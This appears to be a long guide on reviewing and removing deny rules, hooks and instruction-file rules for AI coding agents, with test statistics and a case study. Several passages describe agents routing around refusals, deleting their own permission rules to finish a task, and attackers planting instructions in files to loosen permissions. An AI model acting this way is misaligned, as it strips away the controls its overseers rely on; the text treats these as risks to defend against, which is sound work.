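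One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's tests shows how these problems combine. An agent had once run `git reset --hard` after an interrupted merge and deleted uncommitted notes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated the situation six times with a newer model, three times with the guard hook and three times without. The agent never tried the command. With only six trials, however, the 95% upper bound on how often it would try is 39% (from the exact formula, since 3/*n* is a poor approximation for small *n*), and the reconstruction may have missed whatever triggered the original mistake. The same hook also blocks forced pushes and recursive deletions, which agents had requested weeks earlier, so removing it because of this test would also have removed the protection against those commands.

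### Who pays for keeping a block and who pays for removing it

The time lost to an unnecessary block is usually spread over many people. Suppose 20 developers each lose five minutes to a false block twice a month. Together they lose 40 hours a year, but each loses only two. If one developer spends an eight-hour day investigating and removing the block, the team gets that time back in under three months. The developer alone would need four years to get it back, so it is easier to put up with the interruptions.

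Removing a block also carries a personal risk. Nobody notices a removal that goes well, but if the agent later deletes something, the repository's history shows who removed the block. Someone who keeps an unnecessary block for years will probably never have to explain the hours it wasted.

We found no research on blame for removing agent constraints, and the nearest evidence, which concerns firewall rules, is weak. In a survey reported by IT Security Guru (2016), a quarter of security professionals admitted they were afraid to turn off firewall rules they had inherited, and about a third had inherited more than half of their rules. In eWeek's *1 in 10 IT Pros Cheat Firewall Audits, Survey Finds*, a source blames the growth of old rule sets on the fear that a deletion will interrupt the business. FireMon, whose marketing chief comments on the 2016 survey, sells software for managing firewall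 rules, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Deleting a firewall rule that lets traffic through can also stop a service within minutes, so the administrator learns of the mistake and can restore the rule, whereas deleting an agent's deny rule breaks nothing at first, and the mistake may be discovered only months later, after data has been lost.

A manager can test whether fear of blame is the obstacle by accepting written responsibility for a proposed removal. If the removal then goes ahead, fear of blame was probably holding it up. If it doesn't, showing the team the total harm from false blocks may help more.

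### Narrow exceptions and distant owners

Sometimes a team wants to keep a block but allow one harmless case. Deny rules make this difficult, because they take precedence over allow rules. To permit `aws s3 ls` despite the ban on `Bash(aws *)` described earlier, a team has to replace the deny rule. It has three main options:

- It can deny each dangerous `aws` command separately. Any command missing from the list is no longer blocked, including those that Amazon adds later.
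- It can delete the deny rule and allow only `aws s3 ls`. Other `aws` commands then go to a person or a classifier for approval, and either may approve a dangerous one. Adding an ask rule for `aws *` wouldn't help, because it would override the allow rule too.
- It can write a hook that refuses every `aws` command except `aws s3 ls`. This matches the team's intention most closely, but the team has to test the script and make sure it fails closed.

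Each option takes more work or gives less protection than the original line, so a team may reasonably live with the false blocks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard hook once blocked a harmless edit because the text quoted a forbidden command, and the same false block happened again weeks later. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi owned the whole system, so the main obstacle can't have been blame or the need for another team's permission. Probably nobody had thought narrowing the pattern was worth the effort. A team can find out how much precedence contributes by trying to write the exception it wants. If that takes ten minutes, precedence isn't the reason the block is still there.

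Managed settings are hard to remove partly because the developers who run into false blocks can't change them. The platform or security team that can change them rarely sees the lost time but will have to answer for an incident. A central rule may also cover projects with different needs. If each project has a 90% chance of not needing the rule, independently of the others, the chance that none of 20 projects needs it is only 12% (0.9²⁰). If any project does need it, the central team has to keep the rule for everyone or make exceptions for some projects. An organisation can gauge this obstacle by counting the requests to change managed settings it received in the past year and checking how long each took to get an answer. A low count isn't necessarily reassuring, since developers may have stopped asking or moved to a tool the settings don't cover.

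### Rules that nobody sees

Every line in an instruction file takes up context, and many projects limit the file's length. Both give maintainers a reason to prune. A deny rule takes up no context until it refuses something, and no common convention limits how many a team can have. (Codex is a partial exception, because its harness describes the sandbox's file and network permissions to the model at the start of a session.)

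Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository shows that people prune where something forces them to. AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that capped the file's size, and the file shrank to 1,927 words the same day. But the total rule text did not fall, because the rules moved into skills and subfolders that the cap didn't cover. Four days later the total reached 17,366 words, more than three times the starting amount. Permission settings and hook scripts also have no cap, so rules may collect there too.

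*60% of firewalls fail initial compliance checks, says study* (Harme, 2025) reports FireMon's own data, which suggest that about 30% of firewall rules are never used. An agent's deny rule with no matches is harder to interpret, because it may be obsolete or it may guard against something rare and severe.

The longer a block exists, the more people and programs come to depend on it. A team whose agent can't run database migrations may have a person run them every Friday, and that person may also check that the backups worked. If the team removes the block, the backup checks may stop too. Someone may also have given the agent a more powerful access token, assuming the block would catch any misuse. Removing the block is then more dangerous than it would have been in its first week, even if the agent's behaviour has improved.

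A team can test whether developers know which blocks apply to their project by asking them to name the blocks without opening the settings. To find hidden dependencies on a block, the team can remove it in a disposable copy, run its normal procedures there and see what changes. It should also ask what people stopped doing once the block was in place, because a test run won't show that.

### Constraints as a ratchet

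Osmani recommends that teams add a lasting constraint after each agent mistake and remove constraints only "when a capable model has made them redundant". He calls this practice a ratchet, after the mechanism that turns in only one direction.

Osmani gives an example of a removal that met this condition. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early as it approached its own estimate of its context window's limit, so he had built software around it to compensate. This behavior is largely gone in Opus 4.6, and he now considers that software dead code. The condition works well in this case because a developer can remove the software, run some long tasks and see within a day whether the model stops early again.

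It works less well for a hard block. A hard block is redundant only if the model almost never attempts the forbidden action, and if that action is irreversible, showing this takes thousands of trials. The model's capability is a poor substitute for those trials. In McMillan's experiment, the more capable Opus 4.6 followed a simple rule less often than Sonnet 4.6 did.

Removing a block only when the model improves is also too narrow a condition, because a block can become redundant without any change in the model. The company may retire the database that the block protected, or branch protection on the server may make a deny rule unnecessary.

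Chakrabarti uses "ratchet" for a different pattern, in which instruction files grow, someone cuts most of the text at once, and the growth resumes. In 11 cases from real repositories, agents satisfied 42.1% of the applicable instructions with the file from before such a cut and 37.5% with the file that replaced it. If blocks follow the same pattern, nobody may remove any of them for a year, and then a frustrated developer may turn them all off, including the ones that still matter.

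### Organisational rules and firewalls as analogies

Organisations have also had difficulty removing rules for people. *The Dynamics of Rules* (March, Schulz and Zhou, 2000) uses the history of Stanford University's written rules to study how such rules change. In their account, rule-making depends on attention, which goes to problems and later moves elsewhere. This would explain why people add a block after an incident with a coding agent but are not prompted to remove it later, since an outdated block causes no incident. The book draws on one university, and Stanford Graduate School of Business describes its conclusions as "speculations".

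A university official can quietly stop enforcing a pointless rule, which then does little harm even if it stays in the rulebook, but a harness applies a deny rule every time until someone deletes it. According to Chakrabarti, earlier work by Schulz found that new rules appeared more slowly as existing ones accumulated. That slowdown may not occur in a repository, because a coding agent can propose and write a rule in a minute, more easily than a university can.

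*A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 corporate firewall rule sets for 12 common errors. Nine of the errors appeared in more than half of the rule sets, and more complex sets had more errors. A newer version of the firewall software had safer default settings that should have prevented five of the errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.63 to 7.17. Wool's most likely explanation is that companies kept their old rules when they upgraded, and those rules still had the same effects. A follow-up with 84 rule sets, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), confirmed the link with complexity and found no improvement in newer versions. Similarly, switching to a better AI model doesn't remove the rules a team wrote for the previous one.

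The comparison is limited because the errors Wool studied are rules that let too much through. A firewall that is too open inconveniences nobody until an attack, whereas an overly strict deny rule interrupts work and gives people a reason to have it changed. Overly strict blocks might disappear faster than overly permissive firewall rules, unless the agent finds another route after each refusal without the developer noticing. Wool also studied each rule set at a single point in time and did not measure deletions. The samples came from organisations that had sought an audit, so they may include more badly configured firewalls than usual.

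### When removal should be difficult

The best-known argument for leaving old rules alone is Chesterton's fence. In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton imagines a reformer who wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first finds out what the fence is for. A developer who finds an unexplained ban on `git push --force` is in the first reformer's position, and the ban may be the reason there have been no recent accidents.

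Chesterton's argument does not make any rule permanent. The developer can remove the ban after learning that it protected a branch that no longer exists. The argument does not work when nobody can discover a rule's purpose because its author has left and there is no record. Testing is then a poor substitute because rules can overlap. If a deny rule and branch protection both stop forced pushes to the main branch, removing either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but removing both exposes the branch. Chakrabarti points out that ruling out every such overlap among *n* rules could require testing all 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 550 billion for 39 instructions, the median number in a file.

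Recording the reason for each rule avoids most of this work. In one of Chakrabarti's experiments, AI maintainers repeatedly revised a set of instructions for writing tasks with hidden requirements. Those that could attach a comment to each instruction, describing the failure that prompted it, ended with sets 1.4% larger than the reference. Without comments, the sets were 211.3% larger than the reference and satisfied no more of the requirements. The tasks were artificial, but the result supports keeping rule records. Chakrabarti still advises involving a person in deletions and excluding safety-related instructions from automated pruning.

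Some difficulty in removing a block is useful when the block prevents irreversible harm. Keeping an unnecessary block wastes a known amount of time each month, while a company that removes a necessary one can lose its data. People are also most tempted to switch off a block during an outage or just before a deadline, when they are most likely to misjudge the risk. And an agent that can edit its own settings could remove the block without anyone deciding that it should.

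The causes described above make a rule hard to remove regardless of what it protects. A managed deny rule against an unfashionable package manager can be as hard to remove as one that protects customer records, and a block with no recorded reason may survive longer than a well-documented one that matters more. A team that wants a particular block to be hard to remove can require a second person to approve any change to it, instead of relying on a slow approval queue or a forgotten reason to keep it in place.

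## Reviewing, relaxing and removing rules

An outdated block causes no incident, so nothing prompts a team to remove it. A regular review provides that prompt and makes each removal a group decision, so no single developer takes the blame if the removal causes problems.

### Running a review

Each rule record should give the date of the rule's next review. The team should move that date forward when it adopts a new model, when the code the rule covers is refactored, or when overrides rise. An override occurs when a person bypasses the rule, for instance by making an edit by hand after the harness refused it or by committing with `--no-verify`. Busy months produce more overrides even when nothing is wrong, so the team should divide the number of overrides by the number of times the rule applied.

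KubeDojo's *Operating the Harness*, an online training module, suggests a weekly meeting with people from documentation, security and developer productivity. It also suggests scanning for outdated rules every week if agents merge five changes a day, and every month if the project releases quarterly. It gives no data to support these intervals, and a small team may need to meet less often.

The meeting needs the rule's owner, a developer who often runs into the rule, and someone who would have to repair the damage if an agent broke it. If the rule is in managed settings, an administrator who can change them should also attend, because otherwise the group can only request the change.

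The owner brings four counts for each rule to the review: times triggered, false blocks, overrides, and incidents (including near misses). The harness's log shows how often the rule triggered, but someone has to read the refused actions to identify the false blocks. The team should also check a sample of the actions the rule allowed, because the refused actions don't include the violations it missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends this kind of sampling for automated monitors. It also says that every emergency bypass should leave a record of who was responsible, why it was used, what it covered and what has to happen next.

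Suppose a bad edit to the build configuration once stopped a team from compiling its program for half an hour, and the team responded with a deny rule for those files. Over the past three months, the harness refused 120 edits. A developer who reviews them judges that six would have broken the build and 114 were harmless. If each broken build takes 30 minutes to repair and each false block wastes five, the rule wasted 570 minutes to prevent 180 minutes of repairs. It would save time overall only if more than one in seven refused edits were harmful (the share *s* at which 30*s* = 5(1 − *s*)), so the team should relax it.

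| Outcome | When to choose it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The rule still prevents harm at an acceptable cost | Branch protection on the main branch |
| Rewrite | The aim is right but the text or pattern is wrong | A block on `.env` that also refuses the harmless `.env.example` |
| Raise | Agents keep breaking a clear rule, or a near miss could have done irreversible damage | An instruction to run the relevant tests becomes a merge check |
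| Lower | Violations are reversible and cost less than the false blocks | The block on the build configuration |
| Delete | The cause has gone, or another control covers all of the harm | A rule about a retired database |

The team should record the figures and the reason even when it keeps a rule, so that the next review can start from them.

Temporary exceptions need reviewing as well. KubeDojo describes how someone relaxes a check during an outage and forgets to restore it, and agents later treat the exception as normal policy. It recommends giving every exception an owner, a scope, a review date and a removal condition. If exceptions are in a structured file, the build server can reject changes once an exception has expired.

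### Lowering a block in stages

A team that isn't sure a block is still needed can lower it one stage at a time. This plan is for the block on the build configuration:

| Stage | What happens when the agent tries an edit | Observe for | Stop and go back if | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard block | The harness refuses and logs it | Three months, with someone reading the refusals | More than one in seven would have broken the build (keep the block) | None needed |
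| Ask for approval | A person decides | 60 requests | Seven would have broken the build | Move the pattern from the ask list to the deny list |
| Log only | The edit goes ahead and a hook records it | 60 edits, including those for at least one release | Seven break the build | Restore the ask rule |
| Written guidance | The edit goes ahead, and a line in AGENTS.md explains how to make it safely | Three months, then a test with and without the line | More than one in seven breaks the build | Turn the log back on and restore the ask rule |
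| Deletion | The edit goes ahead | Until the next scheduled review | The original failure returns | Restore the line from the repository's history |

The limit of seven harmful edits in 60 allows for chance. If 5% of edits are still harmful, as in the past three months, the trial has about a 3% chance of reaching seven. If the true share is 20%, it has about a 97% chance. A stricter limit, such as two, would stop the trial about 81% of the time even if the share were still 5%. An edit that does irreversible damage should end the trial whatever the count.

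In the approval stage, the team can't rely on the refusal count alone, because people often approve actions they should refuse. A second person should check some of the approved edits. The agent should also work during office hours at this stage, because an approval request made at night would wait until morning.

The team should test each change. Moving a pattern from the deny list to the ask list has no effect if another settings file still denies it, because a deny rule at any level overrides an ask rule. Asking the agent to make a harmless edit to a file that matches the pattern will show whether the edit is still blocked. The team should also change one rule at a time, or it won't know which change caused a new problem.

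The log-only stage doesn't prevent harm. This is acceptable for a broken build, which a developer can repair in half an hour, but not for deleted customer data or a leaked password. For such actions, the team should run the log-only stage in an isolated environment, with a disposable copy of the project, invented data, and no network access or working credentials for live systems. Even 100 clean runs there are consistent with a true violation rate of about 3% (the 3/*n* bound), so many of these blocks should never be relaxed further than requiring human approval. Jarmak recommends a permanent minimum of human approval and widening the agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action. Good results in one class, such as 60 safe edits to build files, don't count as evidence for another, such as database migrations.

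A live trial of a dangerous action can be safe if another control stays in place. A team could switch its deny rule for forced pushes to log-only while the server still protects the main branch. An attempt to overwrite that branch would then fail and leave a log entry. If the team later deletes the deny rule, it should note in the rule record that branch protection is now the only control, so that nobody removes that protection as a duplicate.

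The stages are for dangers that still exist but may have shrunk. If the team has retired the database a rule protected, it can delete the rule immediately.

### Testing a written rule by removing it

Before deleting a line from an instruction file, a team can give the agent the same tasks with and without that line. It is best to compare the results task by task, because tasks vary in difficulty and comparing two averages mixes that variation with the line's effect.

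Both versions of a task must start from the same state. Jarmak recommends keeping the same versions of the model, harness, prompts, repository, tools, permissions and scoring program, and repeating each configuration at least three times. One of Jarmak's own planned experiments did not meet the same-state requirement, because the system received a modified repository in one version and the original in the other.

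Suppose a team runs 40 tasks and counts a task as compliant only if the agent followed the rule in all three repeats:

| | Compliant without the line | Not compliant without the line |
|---|---|---|
| **Compliant with the line** | 30 | 8 |
| **Not compliant with the line** | 1 | 1 |

McNemar's test, which Jarmak recommends for results of this kind, uses only the nine tasks where the outcomes differ. If the line had no effect, each task would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as eight to one would then be 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹, or about 0.039. The line probably has an effect, so the team should keep it if compliance matters.

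A test may be too small to detect a line's effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the line is useless. Even if the line made no difference in any of the 40 tasks, it could still matter in up to about 7.5% of similar ones. The team should therefore decide before testing how large a loss it would accept, and run enough tasks to detect a loss of that size.

The team also needs to measure effects beyond the deleted rule's own purpose. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, a 2026 comparison of agents that simulate and develop software, the researchers had models write a program from a list of security rules for network traffic, then deleted one rule at a time. When they deleted a rule about overlapping fragments of data, the attacks it covered got through in 4 of 76 tests, up from 0 of 84. An attack covered by another rule that was still in the list got through in 6 of 39 tests, up from 3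 of 42. The second increase could easily be chance, but checking the other rules and the project's tests takes little extra work once the runs exist.

If a file contains several kinds of text, the team can remove one kind at a time. *Signal or Noise?* (2026), a benchmark of skill files for web development, divided each file into positive rules, prohibitions and example code, and removed one part per run. Testing five combinations of skill and project, with three parts, three repeats and four models, took 180 runs. A team that uses one model could test a single file this way in nine runs per task, plus the runs with the full file.

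### Why a new model calls for retesting

In *Harness design for long-running application development* (24 March 2026), Anthropic argues that each part of a harness exists because its designers assumed the model would fail at something without it. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or may become outdated as models improve.

The post's main example is Sonnet 4.5's tendency to finish too early, which Osmani also had to work around. Compaction did not solve the problem, so the harness periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with written notes on the work so far. These resets made every run slower, more expensive and more complicated. Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, so Anthropic removed them. Anthropic's later *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets "had become dead weight". Osmani credits Opus 4.6 with this improvement, but Anthropic had already seen it in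 Opus 4.5.

The engineer in the March post then tried to simplify the rest of the harness. A radical cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer then removed one component at a time. With Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to divide the work into short stages, and the model spent over two hours building a music program without them. But without the planning agent, the applications had fewer features. The agent that tested the finished program also remained useful on difficult tasks. In the music program, it found a recording button that didn't capture any sound. These conclusions come from one engineer's judgement of a few long runs, one of which cost $124, so they are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of each part's effect.

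The components in this example compensated for a weakness that a better model may not have. But a hard block often guards against something the model can do, and that danger may grow as models improve. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic explains that limiting what an access token can do assumes the model can't do much harm with the limited token, which becomes less safe to assume as models improve. Anthropic therefore kept its tokens where code written by the model could not reach them.

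A new model is thus a reason to retest the rules, since some may be ready to relax and others may need to be tightened or added. The team can run the new model in a disposable copy while the old one keeps doing the normal work. It should repeat the test in each rule record, starting with the hard blocks, and then run the with-and-without tests for written rules that address a weakness in the old model. It should also run some ordinary tasks to look for new mistakes that no rule covers. If the team relaxed rules in the same week as the switch, it would be hard to tell which change caused a new failure.

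A team should run the same tests when it changes harness. *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long business tasks, compared seven pairs of runs with and without a skill file written by experts. The file raised Codex's average score by 0.87 points on a five-point scale and Claude Code's by 0.15. The size of this gap is very uncertain because only two of the pairs used Codex and three used Claude Code. Still, a team shouldn't assume that a line it can delete in one tool is also unnecessary in another.

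### Rules that were never true

A review should also compare instruction files with the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked two kinds of statement about software architecture in 3,602 instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. Path claims name a file or folder, such as `src/server/routes/`. Dependency rules state which parts of a program may import other parts or use an outside library.

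A program extracted 41,090 path claims and looked for each path in the repository. It failed to find 2,182 (5.3%), but many of these were examples or referred to the reader's own project. The researchers therefore reviewed a sample of 180 missing paths and found that 76 (42%) were real errors. This suggests that about 2.2% of all the path claims were wrong, similar to the 3.5% they estimated for README files, which are written for people.

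About 56% of the real errors were claims that were wrong when written, such as descriptions of a planned folder that nobody had created. The other 44% became wrong when someone moved or deleted the path. Developers corrected or removed 61% of the claims that went out of date, usually in the same commit as the code change. Those still uncorrected at the end of the study had been wrong for a median of 59 days. Stale paths therefore tend to be fixed either immediately or not for a long time, so the best time to check them is during a refactoring.

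A keyword search for dependency rules found 1,645 candidate sentences. A language model picked out the rules and translated those it could into lists of folders and forbidden imports. Ghimire reviewed every translation, and an ordinary program then checked the code's imports as they stood on the day each rule was written and at the end of the study. Of the 184 rules checked, 33 (18%) were confirmed as broken on the day they were written, and nearly all of these stayed broken. For 26 of the 33, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file.

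The 18% figure is probably too low. The program examined only imports that appear directly in the source code, and when the researchers rechecked 40 rules that had seemed intact, they found violations it had missed in 5 of them. About half of the sentences that stated a dependency rule could not be checked. The study also followed files for a median of only 67 days, so more statements may go out of date over a longer period.

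A rule that much of the code breaks may still be worth keeping, because it may describe a goal. One project told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because it was removing the library. The code contained 132 forbidden imports when the project wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study, so the migration was making progress. Ghimire and Damian recommend marking such rules as goals, because an agent otherwise reads a prohibition alongside dozens of examples that contradict it. A clearer version would be "Do not add imports of MUI. We are replacing the existing ones, so do not copy them." An automated check for this rule should report only new imports.

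### A project that reviews its own history

zmNinjaNg, an app for viewing security cameras, has a documented review routine. Agents write most of its code, and its single maintainer does not read every change. According to zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model*, the maintainer runs two reviews roughly once a month. Neither is compulsory.

In one review, an agent searches the commit history for lessons that nobody recorded at the time. It looks for changes that someone later reversed, repeated fixes to the same part of the program, and bugs that an existing check should have caught. It then proposes new rules or facts, citing the commits that support each one. The first search covered 2,254 commits and led to two new rules for parts of the program and 20 recorded facts. One of the rules came from 63 separate fixes to the app's built-in assistant.

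The other review scores the whole codebase in twelve areas, such as test quality and security. The reviewer may give a score only after running a command that produces evidence for it. The review ends with a ranked list of repairs, some of which become permanent checks.

Both reviews mostly find things to add, so a team that copied only these reviews would still accumulate rules. zmNinjaNg removes rules in other ways. In July 2026, an audit of the instructions' overhead found a verification step that duplicated the build, a testing requirement that applied even to tiny changes, and the same facts in three files. The resulting edit deleted more text than it added. An automated check also limits the main instruction files to 2,000 words in total. It has twice blocked edits that exceeded the limit, and each time someone had to shorten the text. The maintainer can raise the limit, but only by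 editing the check and explaining why.

Another check fails if a rule mentions a file or function that no longer exists. This would catch many of the path errors that Ghimire and Damian found, but it can't show whether a rule is still useful.

In eight months, the project made 2,313 commits and reversed 14. This is encouraging, but the count includes only faults that someone noticed and chose to reverse, and there is no comparison period without the reviews. A routine that depends on one person who knows the whole project may also work less well in a large organisation.

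### Conflicts and ownership

When a rule's owner leaves, someone else should take over the rule or submit it for review. KubeDojo describes a hypothetical company in which a central team supplies default instructions and each project adds its own. The two sets begin to conflict, and each team assumes the other is responsible. A short table listing one owner for each shared setting prevents this.

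To find conflicts, the team can look for rules that apply to the same files or commands and write a task that requires an agent to follow both. If the agent can't, one rule needs an exception. For the earlier rules about running the full test suite and keeping sessions under ten minutes, the team could tell the agent to run only the relevant test file and leave the full suite to the build server. This is better than a general instruction to use good judgement, which would let the agent resolve the conflict differently each time.

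The team should also decide in advance which kind of rule prevails when rules conflict. In zmNinjaNg, binding rules override advice about working methods. If a legal duty conflicts with a convention, the convention has to change. If two owners disagree about rules of equal standing, someone with authority over both should decide and record the reason.

Duplicate rules need attention even if they agree today, because someone may later update only one copy. zmNinjaNg keeps each fact in one place and links to it from elsewhere. Duplicate hard blocks can be useful, though, because the second can still work when the first fails. The team should keep both if the harm they prevent is serious, and note in each rule record that the other exists.

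### Changes proposed by agents

Agents can help by proposing changes to their own rules. They can search logs for false blocks, find references to paths that no longer exist and draft shorter wording. In zmNinjaNg, when something breaks that no rule covered, the agent must propose a new rule as part of the repair, and the maintainer accepts or rejects the rule.

Chakrabarti tested how well a model prunes instructions, using 11 files from real repositories. With the original files, agents satisfied 42.1% of the instructions that applied to their tasks. A model that saw only the instructions deleted 6.0% of them, and agents using the pruned files satisfied 37.6%. When the model could also read the reason for each instruction, which another model had reconstructed from the project's history, it deleted 17.1% and agents satisfied 44.2%. The sample is small and language models judged the results,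 but the results suggest that an agent should see the rule records before it proposes deletions.

A more capable model still needs a record of the reasons for its instructions. In Chakrabarti's artificial writing tasks, all the models that revised instructions without recorded reasons ended up with more instructions than necessary. The excess was 68% for Haiku 4.5 and 572% for the much more capable Opus 5.

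Agents should not approve changes to their own rules. If the harness blocks an action and the agent can edit the settings, the easiest way to finish the task may be to delete the rule. An attacker could also plant instructions in a web page or file to get the agent to loosen its permissions. KubeDojo lets agents list candidates for deletion but, like Chakrabarti, calls for a person to be involved in the decision.

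A rule in AGENTS.md against self-approval would be only written guidance. To enforce it, the team can configure its code-hosting service to require an owner's approval for any change to instruction files, settings, hooks or the scripts that run on the build server. The agent needs its own account without approval rights, because the service can't distinguish an agent from a developer if they share one. Local settings take effect without a merge, so a deny rule and the sandbox should also prevent the agent from editing them. Another agent may review a proposal, but its approval shouldn't count as the owner's.

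Approval is useful only if the owner examines the change. Jarmak suggests replacing "Have you reviewed this?" with a question that requires evidence. For a deleted rule, the form could ask which failure the rule was meant to prevent and which test shows that the failure is no longer likely or that another control stops it. An owner who can't answer should leave the rule in place until someone runs the test.
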